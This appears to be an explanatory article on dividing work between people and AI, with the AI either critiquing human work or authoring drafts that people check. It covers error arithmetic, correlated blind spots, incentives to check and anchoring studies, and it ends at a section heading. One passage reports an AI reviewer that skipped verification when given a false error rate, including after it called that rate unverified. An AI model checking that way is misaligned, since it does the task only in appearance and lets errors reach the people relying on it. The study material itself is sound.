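# AI as critic of human work versus AI as author that humans check

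## Two ways to divide work between a person and an AI

When a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system share a piece of work, one of them usually produces it and the other checks it. Under *AI as critic*, the person produces the work or makes the judgement first, the AI flags possible faults, and the person decides what to do about them. A spelling checker is a very simple critic. Under *AI as author*, the AI produces the work or judgement first, and a person checks it and accepts, edits or rejects it, as when an editor corrects a machine translation before publication. Software of any kind, from a 1980s program running on hand-written rules to a present-day language model, can take either role.

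A doctor planning treatment for a patient with high blood pressure and weak kidneys could use AI in either way. With AI as critic, the doctor reads the record, chooses a drug and dose, and enters the plan. The software checks the plan against the record and raises a flag, which is a claim that something in the work is wrong or missing. In this case, it flags that the dose looks high for the patient's kidney function. The doctor then lowers the dose, or keeps it for a reason that isn't in the record. With AI as author, the software drafts the whole plan from the same record, including the drug and dose, and the doctor reads the draft and signs, changes or rejects it. The patient may well get the same prescription either way.

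One difference between the arrangements is who commits to an answer first. When the AI is a critic, a doctor has to form a view of the patient before the software shows anything. When the AI drafts the plan, the doctor may form a view before opening it but doesn't have to, and a busy doctor will often go straight to the draft.

The two arrangements also differ in what the checker receives. An AI critic gets the patient's record along with the doctor's plan, but a doctor checking an AI's draft gets only the plan and has to open and read the record, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save.

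The two arrangements also differ in what happens when the checker does nothing. If the AI critic flags nothing, because the doctor's plan is sound or because the software missed a fault, the plan goes ahead as it would have without the software. The doctor's own mistakes therefore stand unless the AI flags them and the doctor agrees. If the AI writes the plan and the doctor does nothing, the draft may take effect by itself or wait for a signature, depending on how the hospital set up the system. But a signature takes a second and doesn't prove that anyone read the plan, so the AI's mistakes tend to stand unless the doctor intervenes.

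A single task often includes both arrangements. A writer who asks a language model for comments on a paragraph and gets back a rewritten one is now checking the AI's text. When an AI critic supplies a fix for each problem it flags, and the person accepts the fixes without working them out independently, the AI is the author of those parts. It therefore makes more sense to classify the steps of a task as one arrangement or the other than to classify whole products or jobs.

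### Critiquing systems

Research on AI as a critic goes back about four decades. In the early 1980s, much of medical AI took the form of expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as rules and use it to solve a problem outright. Miller's *ATTENDING* (1983) described a program that instead critiques a physician's own plan for a patient's anaesthesia, which the physician enters before the operation. Miller thought other medical systems in effect tried to tell physicians what to do, and hoped that a critic would be more acceptable in the clinic and avoid some social and legal drawbacks. A companion paper, Miller's *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), describes a method centred on risk, in which the program has to identify and assess the plan's risks and discuss how they trade off against each other. At that stage, ATTENDING was an experimental aid for teaching anaesthesia residents.

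Miller went on to narrower problems. A project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists one critic for ventilator settings and another for drug treatment of high blood pressure. The trauma program TraumAID, by contrast, began by generating its own plans. According to *Critiquing*, an account of that project, TraumAID's builders first made a rule-based expert system with a planner attached. After evaluating it, they faced the question of how to present its plans so that physicians would act on them. They hypothesized that the program should respond to the physician's own actions.

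Barry Silverman, who built critics for several fields, offered a general definition. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) defines an expert critiquing system as a program that takes two inputs, the statement of the problem and the user's proposed solution, and returns a critique of the judgement and knowledge behind that solution. An expert system or an advisory system takes only the problem and returns its own solution. An advisory system that reads the blood-pressure patient's record therefore recommends the same drug and dose regardless of what the doctor had planned, if anything, and leaves any comparison to the doctor. A critic's output is about the doctor's plan and would change if the plan changed.

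*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey written for Canada's defence research agency, divides critics by how they find faults. A comparative critic solves the problem itself, compares its solution with the person's, and comments on differences that exceed some threshold. ATTENDING, for example, broke a physician's plan into goals and subgoals and evaluated each one, from the top down, with its own solution generator. An analytical critic tests the person's work against rules and constraints, without producing a solution of its own. JANUS, a kitchen design program, checked the designer's layout against rules about bad spatial relations between kitchen units.

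A comparative critic works poorly on problems with several good answers, because it flags sound solutions merely for being different. If its solution differs fundamentally from the person's, it can only point to the merits of its own and cannot explain what is wrong with the person's. Irandoust adds that users may drift towards making their work resemble the machine's, which is fine for trainees whose teacher really is better than they are, but worrying for anyone else. An analytical critic does not flag unusual solutions as long as they break no rule, but it misses every fault for which nobody wrote a rule. Irandoust also considers it more intrusive, because it accompanies the user through the task, while a comparative critic waits for a nearly finished result.

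A comparative critic produces a complete answer, so its owner could turn it into an author simply by showing that answer first. Silverman and Wenig's own expert critics contain a small expert system that solves selected parts of the problem. Other components compare its solution with the user's, determine whether a difference is worth mentioning, and phrase the comment. For software of this kind, choosing between critic and author means choosing when and how to present the system's answer.

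Analytical critics are different, since they can be useful while being quite unable to do the task. Silverman and Wenig point out that a spelling checker cannot write a memo and a medical critic cannot interview and diagnose a patient. Their explanation starts from the kind of mistake that a competent person makes. For any task there is a set of facts to consider and steps to take, and an expert usually has most of them in view. Some of the rest the expert knows perfectly well but is not attending to just then. Reminding the expert of those takes only a list of things that people tend to overlook, which is far less than the knowledge needed to solve the problem from scratch. (Where the person never had the knowledge, Silverman and Wenig hold that a reminder will not do and the program has to teach.)

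The evidence that Irandoust collects mostly fits this. HYDRA, another kitchen-design program, had only 24 critique rules but helped both amateur and expert designers. Kuilboer and colleagues tested the idea in general practice, with human reviewers in place of the software. The reviewers commented on 87 patient visits using only the electronic record, and asked for missing information 90 times. After the doctors had answered 64% of those requests, the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged, altered the other 26% and added 15 new ones, so partial information was enough for most comments. But the reviewers were experienced and filled gaps by inference, and Irandoust doubts that software of the time could have done this as well.

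Partial knowledge of a field is not always enough for an AI critic to be useful. Irandoust concludes that critics can work even in a loosely defined field such as design, as long as solving a problem there means satisfying a set of constraints. They had done less well in medical diagnosis, although its goals are clearer. Irandoust's explanation is that partial knowledge does not help enough there. Language models have loosened this limit, since they can comment on nearly any text without anyone writing rules for it. But those comments can be wrong, and the person reading one often cannot tell whether it identifies a fault in the work or only reflects a different answer the model would have given.

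### The antibody identification assistant

The best-known early test of a critic took place in blood banking. Before a transfusion, a laboratory has to identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack donated red cells. A technologist tests the patient's blood against sample cells with known markers and rules antibodies out from the pattern of reactions. According to Irandoust, the antibody identification assistant, AIDA, checked the technologist's work as it was done for steps done wrongly, steps left out and an incomplete protocol. It then checked for a final answer that did not fit the test data or was improbable to begin with. For example, an answer of "anti-E alone" in an Rh-negative patient violated one of its constraints because that combination is very rare.

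Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared two groups of medical technologists on four cases. One group worked with AIDA as a critic, and the other had no decision support. The group with AIDA had a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis (p < 0.000005). A gap this large would almost never occur by chance if the critic made no difference, but the p-value doesn't measure how many patients would benefit.

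One of the four cases lay partly outside what AIDA's rules covered. When a partly automated system reasons wrongly, it usually leads its users into error too. On this case, the technologists with the critic still tended to do better than those without, though Guerlain and colleagues call the difference only a trend, which usually means it was too weak to rule out chance. Their explanation is that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, while the computer can check theirs for errors.

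That comparison was between a critic and no help, so it cannot show that a critic is better than an author. Irandoust reports another study by Guerlain's group that compared the two roles. In one condition the computer critiqued the technologist's work, and in the other it did that work itself. Where the computer's knowledge was adequate, the groups did not differ statistically in their errors. In a case where it was inadequate, misdiagnoses rose by 29% among users of the automated version. Irandoust gives no base rate, so the 29% could be percentage points or a relative increase, and it comes from a single case. Still, the pattern suggests that a critic has an advantage when the machine is wrong, with no sign of one when the machine is right. Irandoust's explanation, that users of a critic "stay in charge and vigilant", is a guess that the error rates alone cannot confirm.

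### Four neighbouring arrangements

Several common uses of AI resemble one of the two arrangements but work differently. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, further readers decide whether to recall the patient (arbitration). A clinic can let an AI replace one of the two, often the second reader. If the readings are independent, the AI and the radiologist each work from the image alone, and their answers are compared only afterwards. The AI therefore neither criticises the radiologist's reading nor drafts one for approval.

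An AI can also sort cases by risk before anyone looks at them. The score then determines how many people read each case. For example, two people might read a case with a high score, one might read a case with a low score, and perhaps nobody would read those with the very lowest scores. Breast-screening trials have tested both this kind of sorting and replacing a human reader with AI. A wrongly low score does a kind of harm that a critic's failure to flag a problem does not, because it removes a human reading that would otherwise have happened.

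Some software shows its marks while the person works, such as circles around suspicious spots on a scan. It acts as a critic if the circles appear after the radiologist has recorded a reading. If they are on the image from the start, the AI has in effect gone first on the circled spots, because the radiologist has not yet committed to a reading. Systems that critique work in progress have the same timing problem. In one study that Irandoust cites, designers often called up a critic so late that repairing the design was too expensive. Critics that interrupted on their own came early enough but could disrupt the designer's concentration.

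Finally, one AI can check another. A language model drafts a report, a second model lists the draft's faults, and the first revises it. AI is then both author and critic, with no human judgement involved. A person who reads the final version is still checking an AI's work, but probably has fewer errors left to find. Those errors may be easier or harder to spot, and if the second model misses the same kinds of errors as the first, they will remain in the report.

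### Measures and kinds of error

Two numbers describe how well a checker tells faulty work from sound work. Sensitivity is the share of faulty work that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound work that it leaves alone. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 prescriptions, of which 50 contain an error. If it flags 40 of the 50, its sensitivity is 80%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 sound prescriptions, its specificity is 90%. Even with these rates, 95 of its 135 flags, about 70%, are false. This happens whenever errors are rare, and a pharmacist working through the flags will spend most of the time on sound prescriptions.

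Essays, programs and reports can each contain many errors, so it is more natural to count errors than cases. The catch rate is the share of errors in a piece of work that a checker, human or AI, finds. An editor who finds six of the ten mistranslations in a document has a catch rate of 60%. All of these figures can describe the AI alone, the person alone or the two together, and a critic with a sensitivity of 80% adds nothing to the result if the doctor dismisses every flag.

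Errors that come from relying on a machine fall into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine was silent: a doctor overlooks a dangerous pair of drugs because the interaction checker showed no warning. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the machine's output said so: the doctor changes a correct dose after a false flag. (AIDA's designers used the same two words for slips in the technologist's own procedure, which is a different sense.)

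A study of diagnostic software suggests how often commission errors might occur. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Friedman and colleagues (1999) had 216 students, residents and faculty physicians list possible diagnoses for a set of cases, consult a diagnostic program and then list them again. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after. People gained the correct diagnosis in 232 cases and lost it in 117, a net gain of 115. The 117 look like commission errors, but the study had no control group, so some of these people might have dropped the right answer on any second look. A net improvement can still include a good deal of harm, since people here lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained.

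Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. For example, a driver may see that a road is marked as closed but turn into it anyway because the satellite navigation shows a route through it. Complacency is checking a machine less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An editor who found no mistakes in ten machine-translated contracts, and so only skims the eleventh, may never see the evidence of an error. Light checking is not complacent when a mistake would do little harm, as in a machine-translated lunch menu.

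Both can occur in either arrangement. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted plan without reading it is complacent, and so is a doctor who stops rereading their own plans because they assume the AI critic will flag anything serious.

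## How errors get through each arrangement

Counting what can go wrong at each step shows how many errors each arrangement lets through. Suppose a clinic issues 1,000 prescriptions, each either right or wrong.

With AI as critic, the doctor writes all of them and gets a share *h* wrong. The AI catches a share *c* of those errors, and the doctor acts on a share *u* of the correct flags. The AI also raises false flags on a share *f* of the sound prescriptions. The doctor wrongly obeys a share *g* of these and so spoils a prescription that was fine. Altogether:

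remaining errors = *h*(1 − *c*·*u*) + (1 − *h*)·*f*·*g*

If, for illustration, *h* = 10%, *c* = 70%, *u* = 80%, *f* = 10% and *g* = 5%, the doctor makes 100 errors in 1,000 prescriptions. The AI flags 70 of them and the doctor fixes 56. That leaves 44 errors, 30 that the AI missed and 14 where the doctor dismissed a correct flag. The AI also flags 90 of the 900 sound prescriptions, and the doctor spoils four or five of those. The final error rate is 4.85%.

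With AI as author, the AI drafts all 1,000 and gets a share *a* wrong. The doctor catches and fixes a share *d* of the wrong drafts, but makes a harmful edit to a share *w* of the sound ones:

remaining errors = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)·*w*

If *a* = 5%, *d* = 30% and *w* = 1%, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts and the doctor catches 15, which leaves 35. Harmful edits add nine or ten more, for a final error rate of 4.45%, slightly better than the critic's 4.85%. The doctor's checking contributes little to this result, since 5% of the drafts would have been wrong if nobody had read them. The author arrangement does better because the AI started with half as many errors as the doctor, and only while *d* exceeds 22%.

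Changing one number at a time, and leaving the rest alone, gives these final error rates:

| Change | AI as critic | AI as author |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.85% | 4.45% |
| AI drafts wrong, *a* = 2% | 4.85% | 2.38% |
| AI drafts wrong, *a* = 10% | 4.85% | 7.90% |
| Critic's catch rate, *c* = 50% | 6.45% | 4.45% |
| Critic's catch rate, *c* = 90% | 3.25% | 4.45% |
| Person's catch rate, *d* = 10% | 4.85% | 5.45% |
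| Person's catch rate, *d* = 60% | 4.85% | 2.95% |

A small change in either AI's accuracy could reverse the ranking. The two arrangements would tie if the critic caught 75% of errors instead of 70%, or if the author got 5.6% of drafts wrong instead of 5%. The values of *a* and *c* also tend to improve together, since a model that writes better prescriptions will usually spot more faults in the doctor's. But even if the critic caught every error, 2.45% of prescriptions would end up wrong, because the doctor would still dismiss a fifth of the correct flags and follow a few false ones.

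The benefit therefore depends on how the doctor treats flags. A doctor who obeyed every flag would finish with 12% wrong, worse than the 10% without AI. A doctor who grew careless because the AI was checking the work would also lose some of the benefit, though *h* would have to rise from 10% to about 22% to cancel all of it.

A human checker's edits can do more harm than good. With *d* = 30% and *w* = 1%, this happens with the doctor's edits when the AI gets fewer than about 3.2% of drafts wrong.

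### Shared blind spots

The catch rates *c* and *d* depend on which errors the other party makes, so overall accuracy doesn't determine them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives the example of two models that each get 90% of cases right. One makes its mistakes on the same cases as the clinicians, while the other tends to be right where they go wrong. The two models would make equally many errors as authors, but only the second would be useful as a critic, because it would catch most of the clinicians' errors.

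*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives a mathematical model of people reading mammograms with software that marks suspicious spots. If the person and the software look separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance term. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other, and zero only when their misses are unrelated.

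A made-up audit by Amoei and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Out of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong on 80, the model alone on 60, and both on 15. The clinician's error rate is then 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases, so the real overlap is about twice that. The model is right on 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, or 84%, where independence would give 92.5%. The clinician is right on 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80% instead of 90.5%. The same 15 cases lower both *c* and *d*, so shared blind spots hurt both arrangements. (If the two give different wrong answers, a comparison can still reveal that something is off.)

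Errors overlap in practice, even between systems built separately. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for any program or person.

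In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much the errors of people and AI models overlap on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a factual claim was true. They chose tasks on which both make mistakes. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models they tested. People are therefore better placed than a second model to catch a model's errors, though their own errors are far from independent of the model's. Without AI assistance, panels of three people were right on 36.7% of the questions that one of the models got wrong. This fell to 20.6% when that model's candidate answers were on the screen. The comparison doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that tests of people working without AI overstate how many errors they will catch in an AI's draft.

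Asking a model to think differently from people doesn't reliably fix the overlap between their errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors were positively correlated, and tried prompts that asked the model to correct for human mistakes, argue the contrary view or rely on other information. In nearly all the results, the errors stayed positively correlated. Models' errors also overlap with each other, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap when the models are accurate and when they come from the same developer. A firm that buys its author model and critic model from one company may therefore get a weaker check than it expects.

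In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on breast cancers that two radiologists had missed but that other radiologists could see in retrospect. The models detected 83.0% and 79.8% of these cancers, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the cancers that screening had found. They were somewhat worse at detecting the cancers that radiologists had missed, but an AI critic with those detection rates would still be valuable if it didn't raise too many false alarms.

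The gap was much wider when Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial system on Norwegian screening images. When it flagged the most suspicious 3% of examinations, it caught 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 19.0% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening round that didn't find them. Some interval cancers were probably not visible on the images, so 19% understates how well the system catches real oversights. But using 81.5% as the value of *c* for a critic would be badly wrong, because a critic can only add cancers that the radiologists missed.

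Strigini and colleagues use invented figures to show where improving such a tool helps most. In their example, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult. The tool misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones, and the reader using it misses 18.9% overall. A tenfold cut in the tool's misses on easy cancers lowers the reader's miss rate only to 18.7%, since readers mostly find those cancers without help. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are far rarer. A developer who tuned the tool for average accuracy could therefore put a lot of effort into cases where improving the tool makes almost no difference.

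Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often a model and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases before adopting it. Clinicians would record their own diagnoses, the model would run on the same cases, and reviewers would count how often each was wrong alone and how often both were. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. But shared errors are rare, so a reliable count requires many cases. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would clearly pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

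### Why most flags are false

When errors are rare, even a critic with small blind spots raises mostly false flags, and the share of false flags grows as the human makes fewer errors. If the doctor in the opening example got only 1% of prescriptions wrong instead of 10%, the same critic would raise 7 correct flags and 99 false ones. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-flag rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7%.

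*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate limits the software's usefulness more than its ability to detect attacks does. The Norwegian mammograms fit this pattern. The top 3%, about 30,500 examinations, contained 5,215 cancers, including interval cancers. Although the system ranks mammograms well, about five in six of its flags were on women with no cancer diagnosis in that round.

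When most flags are false, doctors may reasonably pay less attention to each one, and then *u* falls along with *g*. (In screening, radiologists do overrule some correct AI flags.) A critic that flags more can therefore catch more errors while doctors correct fewer. For example, if a new version raised *c* from 70% to 80% but made doctors pay less attention to its flags, lowering *u* from 80% to 60%, they would fix 48 errors in 100 instead of 56.

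An AI author raises no flags, but rare errors affect the person checking its drafts in a similar way. If the AI gets 1% of drafts wrong, the doctor reads 99 sound drafts for each faulty one, and nothing on the page shows which one is faulty.

### When checking pays

Whether that reading is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how much harm an error would do. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with short financial briefs. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to check them against the companies' filings. Because the reviewer was an AI model, the results are not direct evidence of how people check.

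The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and an error that reached the client as 600 minutes lost. Checking the whole brief takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes. If a share *a* of drafts is wrong, sending them unchecked loses 600 × *a* minutes per draft on average. Full checking therefore loses less time than no checking only when *a* is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

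Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer drafts that each contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Its first lookup did much better than chance because the reviewer tended to check suspicious figures first.

Lijo then told the reviewer what share of drafts was wrong and let it decide how much to check. In 96% of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, just above the break-even point, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them.

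Factories have long followed a similar rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule for incoming parts, which says that, given certain assumptions, a company minimises its costs by inspecting either everything or nothing. The briefs didn't quite meet the conditions for this rule, because the first lookup was worth more than the later ones. At a 5% error rate, the average time lost is 30 minutes with no checking, 27 with full checking, and about 23 with a single lookup, which takes 3 minutes and leaves 68% of the errors. By the same arithmetic, one lookup is worth making whenever more than about 1.6% of drafts are wrong. The reviewer almost never did this, though it would have saved only a few minutes per draft.

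A wrong belief about the author's error rate was the larger danger. In another set of drafts, 30% were wrong but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer then made no lookups on 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, against none when the prompt gave the true rate. Skipping checks saved 21 minutes per draft but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer still recognised and corrected every error its lookups exposed. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

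This reviewer's prompt specified its costs, and Lijo points out that a model that calculates as told is following instructions. People rarely know the cost of an error or the author's error rate so precisely. Still, the experiment shows that a checker can let errors through when it reasons sensibly from a wrong number.

### Better authors get less checking

Under the break-even rule, improving the author leaves less reason to check it. In the formula for AI as author, the improvement lowers *a* but also lowers *d*.

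Lijo's mathematical model rests on some strong assumptions. A draft contains at most one important error, which takes the checker 5 minutes to find on average, with diminishing returns to looking longer. Repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and letting one escape loses 600. The checker knows the author's error rate and stops when further looking isn't worth the time. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best choice is to check for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts go out wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the best choice is about 4 minutes, but 0.85% still go out wrong, so the better author saves time without improving the quality of what goes out. Quality improves only when the author's own error rate drops below 0.85%, and then the checker should not check at all. Under other assumptions about how quickly checking finds errors, the share that escapes would rise or fall somewhat as the author improves.

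That checker at least weighs all the harm an error could do. An employee often does all the work of checking but bears only part of the harm when an error gets through. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker's best choice jumps between these options, so two people with almost the same skill at checking may work in completely different ways. A better AI can lead some workers to delegate without checking, which suits them but makes their work less valuable to the employer. This happens in the model even though no one is lazy or biased, so training people to resist automation bias wouldn't solve it.

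Paying for accuracy doesn't solve it cheaply either. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the same error term as the formula above, *a*(1 − *d*), and assume no harmful edits. Suppose a checker earns $1 for each correct item, and careful work raises *d* by 30 percentage points. If the AI gets 5% of items wrong, careful work earns the checker an extra 1.5 cents per item. If the AI gets 0.5% wrong, the extra is 0.15 cents, so the employer would have to pay ten times as much to maintain the incentive. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, adds that a firm may sensibly prefer a less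 reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, careful checking earns the same bonus however good the AI is. The employer already knows the right answer to those items, so a missed planted error does no harm as long as someone removes it before the work is used. But the planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or people will learn to spot only the planted ones.

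### Errors that are rare but very costly

The argument so far for ending checks once an AI author is good enough is least convincing where an error could kill someone. Suppose an AI gets one prescription in 10,000 dangerously wrong, and a full check takes 27 minutes. Even if checks never miss an error, it would take an average of 4,500 hours of checking to catch each one. Preventing a death is surely worth more than that, so here a very low error rate is no reason to stop checking.

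A real check wouldn't be perfect, though. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that better accuracy can make checking more expensive, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If the doctor catches 30% of the dangerous drafts, the break-even point rises to 15,000 hours. Preventing a death may still justify that, but most of the dangerous drafts would get through. Harmful edits also matter much more. In a million drafts, the doctor would catch 30 of the 100 dangerous errors and, at *w* = 1%, make nearly 10,000 harmful edits. Most of those might be minor, but if more than about 30 were as dangerous as the errors caught, the checking would do more harm than good. It would be safer if the checker could only hold a prescription for a second opinion, not rewrite it.

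It's also hard to know that errors are this rare. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule for how many drafts a clinic must audit, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given level. The number is about three divided by that level, which is 67 drafts for 4.5% but about 30,000 for one in 10,000. Few clinics will have audited that many before they start checking less carefully. When the error rate is uncertain, checking too much usually does less harm than checking too little. In Lijo's model, a checker who thinks the author is ten times better than it is loses up to 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who thinks it's ten times worse loses about 7.

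Total harm can also rise while each draft gets safer. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals goes up by half.

Rare errors are also hard to catch when the doctor writes the prescriptions and the AI criticises them. If doctors made this kind of dangerous mistake once in 10,000 prescriptions, a critic with *c* = 70% and *f* = 10% would raise about 1,400 false flags for every correct one, and doctors would soon stop reading them. The critic would need a false-flag rate of about 0.007% for half its flags to be right. A narrow rule, such as flagging only doses many times the usual maximum, might achieve this, but a general critic that comments on everything in the plan almost certainly would not.

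## Who judges first, the person or the AI

How many errors a checker catches also depends on what the checker has already seen. Seeing an answer first can pull a person's or an AI model's later judgement towards it, which makes whoever goes second a less independent check. This effect is called anchoring. When an AI drafts a treatment plan, the doctor reads a drug and dose before choosing one, and may end up closer to the draft than the patient's record alone would justify. When the AI is the critic, the doctor's plan can pull its judgement in the same way.

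*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether order affects people's estimates. The 312 participants, recruited online, saw a possible answer (the anchor) either before or after the information they needed. Each score was the distance between a person's estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull toward the anchor. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came before the information and 0.68 when it came after. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 200, those scores would correspond to estimates of about 149 and 132.

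AI-written text can have the same effect. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and user reviews before rating a product. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the reviews, but the reviews had the same influence in either order. Perhaps a summary is a stronger anchor because it gives readers a conclusion, while they have to draw their own from reviews.

### The flight-planning experiments

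Experienced professionals are also open to this influence. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 airline pilots who had to reroute a flight around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten of them to each of three versions of a planning program. All three displayed the weather on a map and calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route.

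With the sketching version, pilots drew every route themselves, point by point. The constraints version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also showed a suggested route at the start of each case, so it was an author in the sense used here. The sketching version was close to a critic because it responded to the pilot's plan, but it supplied only figures and did not flag problems.

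Every pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud. In one, the computer's suggestion was good. A storm blocked the way, and pilots could pass it to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but headwinds made the southern routes take about 8 minutes longer and use about 3% more fuel. The computer suggested going north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, and three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds.

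In another case, Layton and colleagues deliberately chose a problem that the program would get wrong. Thunderstorms covered much of the way from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, which could have grown and closed the gap.

| Version | Good suggestion: pilots who did not take the better direction | Poor suggestion: pilots who took the poor route |
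|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Constraints | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These numbers are small. Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the counts were four pilots and one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large between two groups of ten would still occur about 30% of the time.

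The four pilots did not obey the computer without thinking. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of them noticed the eastern suggestion, worked out a western route, and saw that it would meet moderate turbulence near the end. They rejected it only for that reason and, with no other candidate, went back to the computer's route. The program had chosen that route to avoid all forecast turbulence, so it was bound to look good in that comparison. Its real weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, which these pilots showed no sign of considering.

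They had the knowledge to do so. After the test, the experimenters asked each pilot to evaluate the full range of possible routes. Smith and McCoy (1991) write in *Enroute Flight Planning*, an early progress report, that the four pilots with the automatic version who had taken the eastern route now judged it a very poor choice. Layton and colleagues therefore consider the label "overreliance" too shallow to explain how pilots who were examining alternatives came to accept a bad one.

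Another case suggests an explanation. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms, and nine of the ten pilots in each of the constraints and automatic groups took the computer's route. Only two of the sketchers did, while six stayed farther from the storm. To draw a route leg by leg, the sketchers had to zoom in on a junction where one possible leg passed close to the forecast storm. This led them to ask what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted. Most pilots who got a complete route from the computer viewed it on the national map, where it seemed fine. Both choices were reasonable, but drawing the route made pilots look at evidence they could otherwise have skipped. Layton and colleagues say they had not foreseen this effect.

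Pilots who had to do the planning themselves did not always plan well. The one sketcher who took the poor eastern route did so without any suggestion from the computer, choosing whichever next leg looked safest and never comparing whole routes. Another went around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route needed. In the remaining case, where going north was quicker and going south left more margin, the computer suggested north. Seven pilots with the automatic version went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference too small to mean much.

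Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, used the results from both professions to conclude that an early suggestion affects how people understand the situation as well as how they compare solutions, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a bad decision.

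The value of an early suggestion depends on how often it is poor and how much harm it then does. Taking the pilots' results at face value, a good suggestion spared four pilots in ten an 8-minute detour, saving an average of about 3 minutes per flight. A poor one led another three pilots in ten to fly between two severe storms. Because that is much worse than a short detour, the computer would have to be right far more often than wrong for its suggestions to be worthwhile.

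### A randomised trial with physicians

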